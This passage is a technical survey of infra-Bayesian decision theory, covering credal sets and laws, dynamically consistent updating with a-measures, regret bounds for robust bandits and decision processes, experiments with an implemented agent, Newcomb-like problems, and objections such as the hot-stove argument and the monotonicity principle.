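One way to build a law is to take a set of environments, let the policy interact with each, and form the smallest credal set that contains the resulting distributions. Different sets of environments can give the same law. Suppose the agent takes a single action, 0 or 1, and the set contains one environment where the outcome is always 0 and another where it is always 1. Adding a third environment, where the outcome copies the action, does not change the law, because whichever action the agent takes, one of the first two already gives the same outcome. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore treat the law, rather than the set of environments, as the hypothesis.

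The theorems about these agents still assume a weaker form of realizability, in which some law in the class must be true. A law is true if the environment always behaves in a way the law allows. It doesn't have to describe the environment completely, and several laws can be true at once.

### A prior over laws

The agent starts with an ordinary prior over laws. If law Λ_i has probability ζ_i, the agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

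Σ_i ζ_i · V_{Λ_i}(π)

So the agent weighs the laws by ordinary probability and takes the worst case only within each law. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory has a single set of priors and a single minimum. The difference matters if every policy earns 0 under one of the laws. If the agent took the worst case over all laws together, every policy would be worth 0 and it would have no reason to prefer any of them. In the weighted sum, that law adds 0 to the value of every policy, so the other laws determine the choice.

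The two stages can still be written as one. The agent's set contains every distribution formed by taking one distribution from each law's credal set and averaging them with the weights ζ_i. The minimum expected utility over this set equals the weighted sum of the laws' minimum expected utilities. For any given policy, the agent is therefore applying maximin expected utility to a set that depends on the prior over laws.

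Learning means doing almost as well as an agent that knew from the start which law was true. The regret of a policy π under a law Λ is

Reg(π, Λ) = max_{π′} V_Λ(π′) − V_Λ(π)

The benchmark is the best guarantee available under the law, which may be much lower than the reward the agent could have got from the environment. If a law guarantees a reward of 0.3 per round from one option and 0.2 from another, an agent that keeps choosing the first and gets 0.3 has met the benchmark, even if the second would have given 0.9 every round.

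A class of laws is learnable if there are policies whose regret tends to zero under every law in the class as the agent discounts later payoffs less and less. Total payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) sets out the theory for credal sets, using losses to minimise instead of payoffs to maximise. Some classes are not learnable because they contain traps. For example, an agent may have to go through one of two doors and never be able to return. If one door is fatal under one law and the other door is fatal under a second law, no policy does well under both.

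An agent that maximises the weighted sum of values will learn any countable, learnable class of laws if its prior gives every law a positive probability. Maximising this sum is the same as minimising the weighted sum of regrets, so the agent's weighted regret is no greater than that of policies known to learn the class. Their weighted regret tends to zero, so the agent's does too. The regret under law Λ_i is at most the weighted regret divided by the law's prior probability ζ_i, so it also tends to zero, but the guarantee is weaker for laws with a small ζ_i.

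### An update that keeps to the plan

An agent could choose its whole policy at the start and never update. To decide as it goes along, it needs an update rule that agrees with that policy. But updating each distribution separately can reverse a plan, as in the urn example. Kosoy and Appel solve this by having the agent keep more information than a probability distribution contains.

An a-measure is a pair (kp, b), where p is a probability distribution, k is a nonnegative scale and b is a nonnegative constant. It assigns a payoff function f the value k·E_p[f] + b. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and it assigns f the lowest value that any of them gives. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the infradistribution must assign 0 to the constant payoff 0 and 1 to the constant payoff 1. A credal set is the crisp case, in which every k is 1 and every b is 0. Kosoy said on AXRP that k tracks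 how probable the present branch was beforehand, and b tracks expected utility in the branches that did not happen.

The update has three steps:

1. In each a-measure, delete the probability of everything the evidence rules out, and leave the remaining probabilities as they are.
2. Add to the constant b the expected payoff from the cases just deleted.
3. Renormalise. Subtract from every constant the value that the set now gives to a payoff of 0, then divide all the scales and constants by whatever number makes a payoff of 1 worth 1 again.

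After step 2, the value of a bet equals the value that the complete plan containing it had beforehand. Step 3 treats every a-measure alike, so it cannot change how the bets rank. The agent therefore prefers the same bet after the evidence as it did before.

Suppose that in the urn, where λ is again the probability of black, yellow pays 1 and the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. Each prior becomes an a-measure with 1/3 on red, λ on black and a constant of 2/3 − λ. The bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − λ) = 1 − λ, which has a minimum of 1/3 at λ = 2/3. The bet on black is worth λ + (2/3 − λ) = 2/3 for every λ. Renormalising changes nothing, because constant payoffs of 0 and 1 already have worst-case values of 0 and 1. The agent therefore bets on black, as it planned to.

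If yellow pays 0, the constant is 0. Before renormalising, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth λ, which can be as low as 0. A bet that pays 1 on both colours is worth 1/3 + λ, which is at least 1/3, so renormalising multiplies each value by 3. The agent then bets on red, which is worth 1, over black, which is worth 0. The table adds an intermediate case and gives the value of any bet that pays x on red and y on black.

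| Payment on yellow | Value after "not yellow" | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x/3 + 2y/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | x/2 + min(y, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 |

Every row has the same evidence but a different bet, so this update violates consequentialism, as Hanany and Klibanoff's does. Unlike theirs, it keeps every prior and attaches a constant to each.

The values in the table are not beliefs about the ball. When yellow pays 0, the agent values every bet as though the ball were certainly red. Once it learns that the ball is not yellow, it would choose a bet that pays 1 on red over a sure payment of 0.9, although the chance of red may be as low as 1/3. This choice follows from the plan it would have made before learning this. At that point, a promise of 0.9 if the ball is not yellow is worth only 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, because there may be no black balls, while the bet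 on red is worth 1/3. But someone who finds the reversals under ordinary updating hard to accept may also find this behaviour hard to accept.

In the urn example, the payment on yellow is fixed. More often, what the agent would have received in another branch depends on what it would have done there, so updating requires knowing the rest of the policy. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin that the agent sees before saying "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, and the agent has no probabilities for them. In the first, naming the side that came up pays 1 and naming the other pays 0. In the second, the agent gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it gets 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

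If the coin lands heads, what the agent should say depends on what it would have said after tails. If it would have said "tails", the constants for the two environments are 0.5 and 0.25. Saying "heads" now has a worst case of 0.25 and saying "tails" has a worst case of 0.5, so it should say "tails". If it would have said "heads", the constants are 0 and 0.25. Saying "heads" now has a worst case of 0.25 and saying "tails" has a worst case of 0, so it should say "heads". An agent that looked only at what could still happen would see no difference between the two answers. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint that one must work out the complete plan before updating therefore applies here too.

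The prior over laws also changes with the evidence. The agent multiplies each law's probability by the gap between the values of a payoff of 1 and a payoff of 0 under that law after step 2, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For a single probability distribution, this gap is the probability of the evidence, so the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. In general, the gap measures how much the value under a law can still change, and a law under which it can't change gets probability 0.

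### Which properties of the 1989 functional survive

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof, a credal set corresponds to a functional that is monotone and superadditive, scales with the payoff, and commutes with adding constants. Kosoy outlined a similar correspondence for infradistributions on AXRP. Each infradistribution gives a functional that is monotone, concave and suitably continuous, and that assigns 0 to the payoff 0 and 1 to the payoff 1. Every such functional also comes from an infradistribution. Concavity means that a mixture of two payoffs is worth at least as much as the same mixture of their values, so hedging can still help. But the functional need not scale with the payoff or commute with adding constants.

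The middle row of the table breaks both rules. A bet that pays 1 on black is worth 1/2, and so is a bet that pays only 1/2 on black. A sure payment of 1/2 is worth 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived both rules from certainty-independence, so an agent that starts with a credal set satisfies their axioms at first but can violate certainty-independence after one update. If every scale is 1 and only the constants b vary, the infradistribution gives the variational model's formula, with b as the penalty on each distribution.

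### Regret bounds

These definitions leave open how fast an agent can learn. In her thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proved rates of learning for bandit problems, in which an agent chooses one option, called an arm, in each round. Each arm has a credal set of distributions over outcomes, and the agent does not know this set. In each round, an imaginary adversary can pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set, and its choice may depend on earlier rounds.

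One of her examples is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips but divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, and the timing of the lights may influence the split. Standard methods for stochastic bandits assume that each setting has a fixed average result. Methods for adversarial bandits allow the results to change from day to day but, with infinitely many settings, assume that they vary smoothly from one setting to the next. Neither assumption holds here, but Kosoy's algorithm can rely on the regularity in the total number of trips. Its regret after N rounds grows no faster than about √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, so with a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on the average shortfall per round falls to about a tenth.

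The benchmark is again the best worst-case result. The theorem also requires the constraints that define the credal sets to be linear in both the unknown parameters and the outcome distribution, and the bound gets worse as those constraints come closer to meeting the space of possible distributions only at its edge. No algorithm can improve on the √N rate in general, because none can for ordinary linear bandits, which are a special case.

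In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) extended the theory to any problem in which each decision has a credal set of possible observations. They call a class of laws learnable if some algorithm's regret after T rounds grows no faster than T^p, for some p below 1, whichever law is true. Their algorithm makes predictions with an imaginary betting market. Each law has a bettor who profits if the law is true and the market's odds conflict with it. Another bettor profits when the market predicts higher payoffs than the agent receives. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. No bettor can hold more than this total, so the market can't contradict a true law or overestimate payoffs for long. The agent then picks actions that either have a good predicted payoff or help to tell the laws apart.

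For linear bandits, this approach keeps the √T rate and reduces the dependence on the dimension Z of the class of laws from Z² to Z. Appel and Kosoy also studied robust Markov decision processes, in which the distribution of the next state comes from a credal set that depends on the current state and action. With S states, A actions, H steps in an episode and T episodes, they proved a regret bound of about H√(S³AT). The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Their bound assumes that an adversary acting within the law could limit the agent's expected total payoff in an episode to 1. This assumption accounts for one factor of H in the improvement, but not for the better rate in T. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they left open whether an efficient one could also achieve the √T rate.

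These decision processes also show how a simple law can be true of a complicated world. When an ordinary process has too many states to learn, states with the same reward can be merged. If one of them leads to failure with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.3, the merged state's failure probability lies in the interval between them. A policy's average reward in the full process is at least what it guarantees in the merged one. If the merged states behave very differently, the interval is wide and the guarantee is weak.

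Planning in such a process is much like ordinary planning. If the number of steps is fixed, the agent works backwards from the last step, choosing the action with the best worst-case value in each state. This is efficient if the agent can quickly find the worst distribution in each credal set. If the process has no last step, but has finitely many states and actions and uses geometric discounting, some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

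Learning efficiently is harder. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a polynomial-time learner with a regret of about √T for one case, where the arms and the outcomes each form a ball and the payoffs and constraints are linear. In the simpler version of their method, the learner keeps a set of average outcomes it considers possible for each arm. It plays the arm whose worst payoff over its set is highest, and enlarges the sets when an observed average falls outside. Because the sets start small, the learner overrates arms it knows little about and so tries them. It is optimistic about which law is true but assumes the worst outcome that law allows. The researchers proved, mostly by themselves, that this version has a regret of about T^(2/3). OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then improved the rate to √T.

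Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so an efficient learner would also give efficient methods for many other problems thought to have none. Two such changes are replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, and letting the arms form a general polytope. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true law is known. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a class in which finding the best arm is easy once the law is known, but learning is still hard. The simplex result is the most troublesome because a simplex is the natural shape for an agent with finitely many possible observations. However, NP-hardness concerns the worst instances of a problem, so classes of laws with more structure may still have efficient learners.

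## Testing infra-Bayesian agents and the objections to them

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first infra-Bayesian learning agent to run as a program. The agent avoids these computational problems by being very small, and it is built for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, such as bandits.

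The agent's belief is an infradistribution, a set that usually has infinitely many members. The program stores only the corners of the set, because the lowest value of any payoff always occurs at a corner. The update never creates new corners, so the program only has to update the ones it has. For each arm of a bandit, it also counts the pulls and the rewards. The designers can combine hypotheses with weights if they are willing to assign probabilities, and without weights otherwise. In each round the agent calculates the lowest expected value of every policy on a fixed list, draws an action from the policy for which that value is highest, and updates.

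An agent with only one a-measure has no minimum to take, so it should behave exactly like a Bayesian. The two agents got the same results in four two-armed bandits with matching random seeds. This confirms that the program works but is not evidence for the worst-case rule.

### Bandits with unknown odds and hidden traps

In one experiment, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change arbitrarily every round within those limits. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. At worst, it earns 0.3 less per round than it could have (0.7 − 0.4). An agent that always pulls the first arm can fall short by 0.5 (0.8 − 0.3).

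Aryal and colleagues compared their agent with Bayesians who were each certain of one corner of the allowed range. The first arm is better at only one of the four corners, where the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would pick the second arm, as the maximin agent does, because the arms' average probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. The experiment shows that maximin can beat a badly chosen prior, but the uniform prior, an obvious choice, does just as well.

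In the second experiment, the trap bandit, the agent has to learn which of two arms is better. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns equal probabilities to the two arrangements of the arms but leaves the probability that the world is risky unspecified. Regret here measures how far an agent falls short of the best policy for someone who knows the true world. All the agents in the table are greedy, meaning they choose whichever arm looks best for the next pull.

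| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior chance of risk 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior chance of risk 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior chance of risk 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Exploring more did little to help the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior. Its median regret was still 595.2 with Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts on it.

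Aryal and colleagues do not state how likely the loss is or how many pulls make up a run, but their figures fit a 1% chance and 100 pulls. A pull of the trapped arm then yields 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average, 9.6 less than a pull of the other arm. A median regret of 9.6 therefore corresponds to a single pull of the trapped arm. After that pull, the agent has some evidence about which arm gives a reward more often, and it avoids the trapped arm.

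It does the same in a safe world, where a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm. Each arm's expected reward is lower if the world is risky, so the agent always evaluates the arms as though the world were risky. It therefore prefers the arm that gives a reward less often, and gets an average reward of about 0.3 per pull instead of a possible 0.7.

Compared with a Bayesian that expects safety, the cautious infra-Bayesian agent does about 39 worse in a safe world and 600 better in a risky one. If these medians are typical, its caution is worthwhile when more than about 6% of worlds are risky. But a Bayesian can be just as careful without an accurate prior. On the same inferred figures, a Bayesian that gives risk a 10% chance also avoids the better arm once it knows which arm that is, because it values that arm at 0.7 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.3. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore has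 the advantage only over a Bayesian that badly underestimates the danger.

The agent's caution also depends on where the designers put the ambiguity. They could have made "safe" and "risky" two separate laws and given each a prior probability, as Kosoy and Appel's theory allows. Each law would then have contained a single distribution for each policy, and the agent would have been an ordinary Bayesian.

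### Newcomb's problem, once and repeatedly

Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem. The agent can take only a closed box or both that box and an open one. The open box holds 1. The closed box holds 10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 |
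| Agent takes both | 11 | 1 |

Causal decision theory judges a choice only by what it causes. It recommends taking both boxes, because their contents are already fixed and the open box adds 1 whatever the closed box contains. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that takes both boxes gets 1, while an agent that takes only the closed box gets 10.

Suppose the agent's policy is to take one box with probability p, and the predictor has accuracy a, between 0.5 and 1. The predictor reads the policy and expects one-boxing with probability q = (2a − 1)p + (1 − a). The expected reward is

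10pq + (1 − p)(11q + 1 − q) = 1 + 10q − p = 11 − 10a + (20a − 11)p

The expected payoff rises with p if 20a is greater than 11, so the agent should always take one box if the accuracy a is above 0.55 and always take both if it is below. At 0.55, every policy has an expected payoff of 5.5. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the best policy in the simulations.

However, the program gives the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depends on the agent's policy. Each policy therefore has one known expected reward, so the agent has nothing to learn and no worst case to consider. It succeeds because it compares whole policies, and an expected-utility maximiser that did the same would also succeed.

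Gelb's 2025 sequence on infra-Bayesianism gives the worst-case rule a larger role. In her version, the agent repeatedly faces a perfect predictor, and the imaginary adversary chooses what the predictor expects. If the agent then acts against the prediction, that branch is a logical contradiction and is scored under the law as though the agent had received the highest possible payoff. The adversary therefore gains nothing by choosing a prediction that the agent would contradict. An agent that takes one box is sure of the large prize, while an agent that takes both gets only the small one because the adversary chooses the prediction that it will take both. If this law is among the agent's hypotheses, the agent must learn to take one box to achieve low regret in the repeated problem.

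The same method handles counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying looks like a pure loss, but the plan to pay earns $4,950 on average. Gelb's agent pays, which is consistent with an update that keeps track of what the agent would have received after tails.

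The method fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. The best policy is to take only the large box when it is full, since the predictor will then fill it. But the adversary can predict that the agent would take both. The large box is then empty, so the agent never sees it full and can't contradict the prediction. It can guarantee only the small prize whatever it would have done with a full box, so it has no reason to learn the better policy.

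Gelb's pseudocausality condition rules out such cases. It requires some optimal policy to differ from each worse policy in at least one situation that can arise under the worse policy. The transparent version fails this condition because the best policy and always taking both boxes can differ only when the large box is full, which never happens to an agent that always takes both. Gelb proves that when the condition holds, policies that become optimal for the law as the agent grows more patient also become optimal for the real problem.

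A little noise can restore the condition. Suppose the large box is sometimes full by accident, with probability ε, even when the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes. If the agent takes only the large box when this happens, it exposes the false prediction. The chance that the false prediction goes unexposed for n rounds is (1 − ε)^n, which is below 1% for ε = 0.01 and 500 rounds. The adversary can no longer rely on false predictions, so with enough rounds the agent learns the better policy. Unlike Aryal and colleagues' experiment, this result uses the minimum over predictions, but it still requires the agent to have a law that describes the predictor correctly.

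### Pessimism and the hot stove

One objection to maximin is that an agent that always planned for the worst would have to plan for a fatal stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent also has a prior over laws. If that prior includes a law that puts a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke, the agent can learn the law and plan accordingly, so it assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

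In the interval bandit, an agent given only the original limits ignores any run of good results from the first arm. If its hypotheses also included a law under which that arm always pays with probability at least 0.6, it could learn to rely on that. In the trap bandit, the agent could learn more about the danger by continuing to pull the better arm, but it soon stops because its designers put both kinds of world inside one hypothesis and it looks only one pull ahead. Kosoy's answer therefore depends on the agent having suitable laws among its hypotheses and a reason to test them.

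In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, David Matolcsi (2023) raised the problem that an agent may learn that a hot stove burns its hand and still have no guarantee that it will leave the stove alone when things go unexpectedly well.

An example from the discussion of his argument makes this precise. A good round gives a reward of 1, a bad round gives 0, and touching the stove subtracts 0.1. The agent's law puts no limits on which rounds are good. In the worst case every round is bad, so the best guarantee is 0, which the agent gets by never touching the stove. A policy of touching the stove only after a good round also guarantees 0. The adversary would have to give the agent 1 before the agent lost 0.1 by touching the stove, so it does better to make every round bad. This policy therefore has zero regret, although in a world with many good rounds the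 agent would keep burning itself without any benefit.

Good luck causes no trouble if a law accounts for most of it. In another of Matolcsi's examples, a round is good unless its number is square-free, meaning not divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1. The agent has no law for this pattern, but it has one under which every round divisible by 4 or 9 is good, which makes at least a third of the rounds good. The full pattern has about 39% good rounds, so the law leaves only about 6% unexplained. A policy of touching the stove whenever the pattern appears would earn about 0.39 − 0.1 = 0.29 per round, less than the third that the law guarantees to an agent that never touches it. An agent with low regret therefore can't follow this policy.

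Ordinary Bayesian learning has a similar gap. If all of an agent's hypotheses treat the observations as independent draws, a perfectly alternating sequence is extremely unlikely under each of them, so the agent can have low regret under every hypothesis and still act badly whenever it sees that sequence. Matolcsi concluded that the infra-Bayesian guarantees were weak but an improvement.

He also pointed out that Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian method that weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, can already learn the kind of partial regularity that motivated infra-Bayesianism. If the even-numbered bits of a sequence are all 0, it comes to predict them with near certainty even when the other bits are arbitrary. This follows from a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane. If the even bits are instead random with a fixed probability, Matolcsi reported, nobody knew whether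 the method always learns that probability. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, though, and Kosoy objects that a version with limited computing power would need a world that is both simple and computable with few resources.

Kosoy first replied to the hot-stove argument that the agent touches the stove to explore, because any learner must sometimes test whether an action that looks foolish has benefits, as early chemists did. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already burned itself many times, and that it was strange for good weather to cancel the guarantee. Kosoy granted that low regret alone does not rule out touching the stove. She still expected natural algorithms to avoid it, since they follow the best policy for some plausible hypothesis and would touch the stove only if that policy included it.

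Kosoy then proposed a stronger requirement, that a learning algorithm should converge to a robustly optimal policy for the true law. A policy is robustly optimal if it is the limit of policies that are best when a little noise is added to the law. With noise, some good rounds happen whatever the adversary chooses, so touching the stove after them is a waste.

Kosoy withdrew the proposal because several laws can be true at once, and they may have no optimal policy in common. In the example, under the law that allows anything, the best policy is never to touch the stove. Under a more specific law, in which touching the stove brings about good rounds, touching it can be best, and if this second law is true then so is the first. Kosoy considered adding a law under which the agent's actions have no effect on what it observes. She thought this might require the agent to hide its random choices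 from the adversary, which could spoil the treatment of Newcomb-like problems. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to keep touching the stove occasionally, since there is always some possible way that touching it could help.

This is a reasonable defence of exploration, which an agent can do less and less often, but it does not explain why an agent should burn its hand whenever it has been lucky. Matolcsi's argument shows that a regret bound is too weak to guarantee good behaviour. It does not show that every agent that meets the bound will behave badly.

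The best remedy he had heard was to add laws that limit how badly, on average, everything unrelated to the stove can go. He doubted that this would work. If the average covers a fixed number of rounds, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will break every such law. If it covers the agent's whole life, the law depends on how long the agent expects to live, and the agent may be unable to test it in time. For instance, if under some law the stove turned things to gold after burning the agent for half its life, the agent could test that law only by being burned for that long.

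### The monotonicity principle

Kosoy and Appel extended their theory in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) to agents that reason about the physical universe and which computations it runs. A procedure called the bridge transform identifies these computations. Kosoy explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that the test is whether the universe would look different if a program had a different output. If it would look the same, one cannot be sure that the universe runs the program. The agent finds itself in the universe by applying this test to its own source code. Its utility depends on which programs run and what they output, so it can care about people it never observes.

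This version of the theory has an uncomfortable consequence, the monotonicity principle, which says that the agent's payoff cannot fall when more programs run. The agent therefore acts as though no event had negative value. If one program is a happy person's life and another is the life of someone who wishes not to exist, the agent cannot want the first to run and the second not to. Kosoy called the principle the "weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework".

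The original bridge transform never lets the agent be certain that a program is not running, because any description of the universe might leave out finer detail, and that detail might contain further computations. If the agent would prefer some program not to run, the worst case is always that it is already running, and nothing the agent does can improve that case. Kosoy's answer to the charge of pessimism does not help here, because the agent can't learn which computations are absent from detail it can't observe.

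Matolcsi has argued that the problem extends beyond physicalism. Suppose that torturing many identical copies of a person is worse than torturing one, but that each further copy adds less badness. An infra-Bayesian agent is offered a deal in which it creates and tortures a person, and in return a child gets an ice cream. In the worst case, unobserved parts of the universe already contain vast numbers of copies of that person being tortured in the same way. If the badness grows with the logarithm of the number of copies and a million already exist, one more adds about a millionth of a unit. The worst case contains no hidden copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, so the child's enjoyment counts in full, and the agent accepts the deal.

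Kosoy replied that this requires the agent's hypotheses to allow anything at all to be running somewhere. Physicalism makes that assumption for mathematical reasons that she suspects matter for learning, but other infra-Bayesian agents need not make it. That limits Matolcsi's argument, but a designer who drops the assumption must still justify excluding hidden suffering that no observation could rule out. Matolcsi noted that counting every copy equally would also avoid the problem. This would not suit physicalism, in which the number of identical copies has no meaning. Kosoy's reason, given on AXRP, is that nobody can say whether a computer that performs every step twice to catch errors is running one copy of a program or two.

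*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) presents a new bridge transform that removes the monotonicity principle. Ogren credits Kosoy with the mathematics. For every possibility, the original transform also includes versions in which more computations run, up to the case where all of them run. The new transform starts from the possibilities in which as few computations run as the hypothesis permits. A hypothesis can then state that a program is not running, and the agent can prefer that it doesn't run.

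Ogren illustrates a drawback of this change with a universe that has one physical state and a computation with two possible results. Under the new transform, an agent that knows nothing about how the state and the computation are related concludes that the computation is not running. If the agent narrows its hypothesis to one of the two results, it concludes that the computation is running. Narrowing a hypothesis should only remove possibilities, but here it adds one. The new transform also turns complete ignorance into confidence that nothing is running, which is odd for a theory meant to account for ignorance. It is not yet clear how much this matters for learning because, as Ogren notes, there is still no definition of regret under which physicalist agents can learn.
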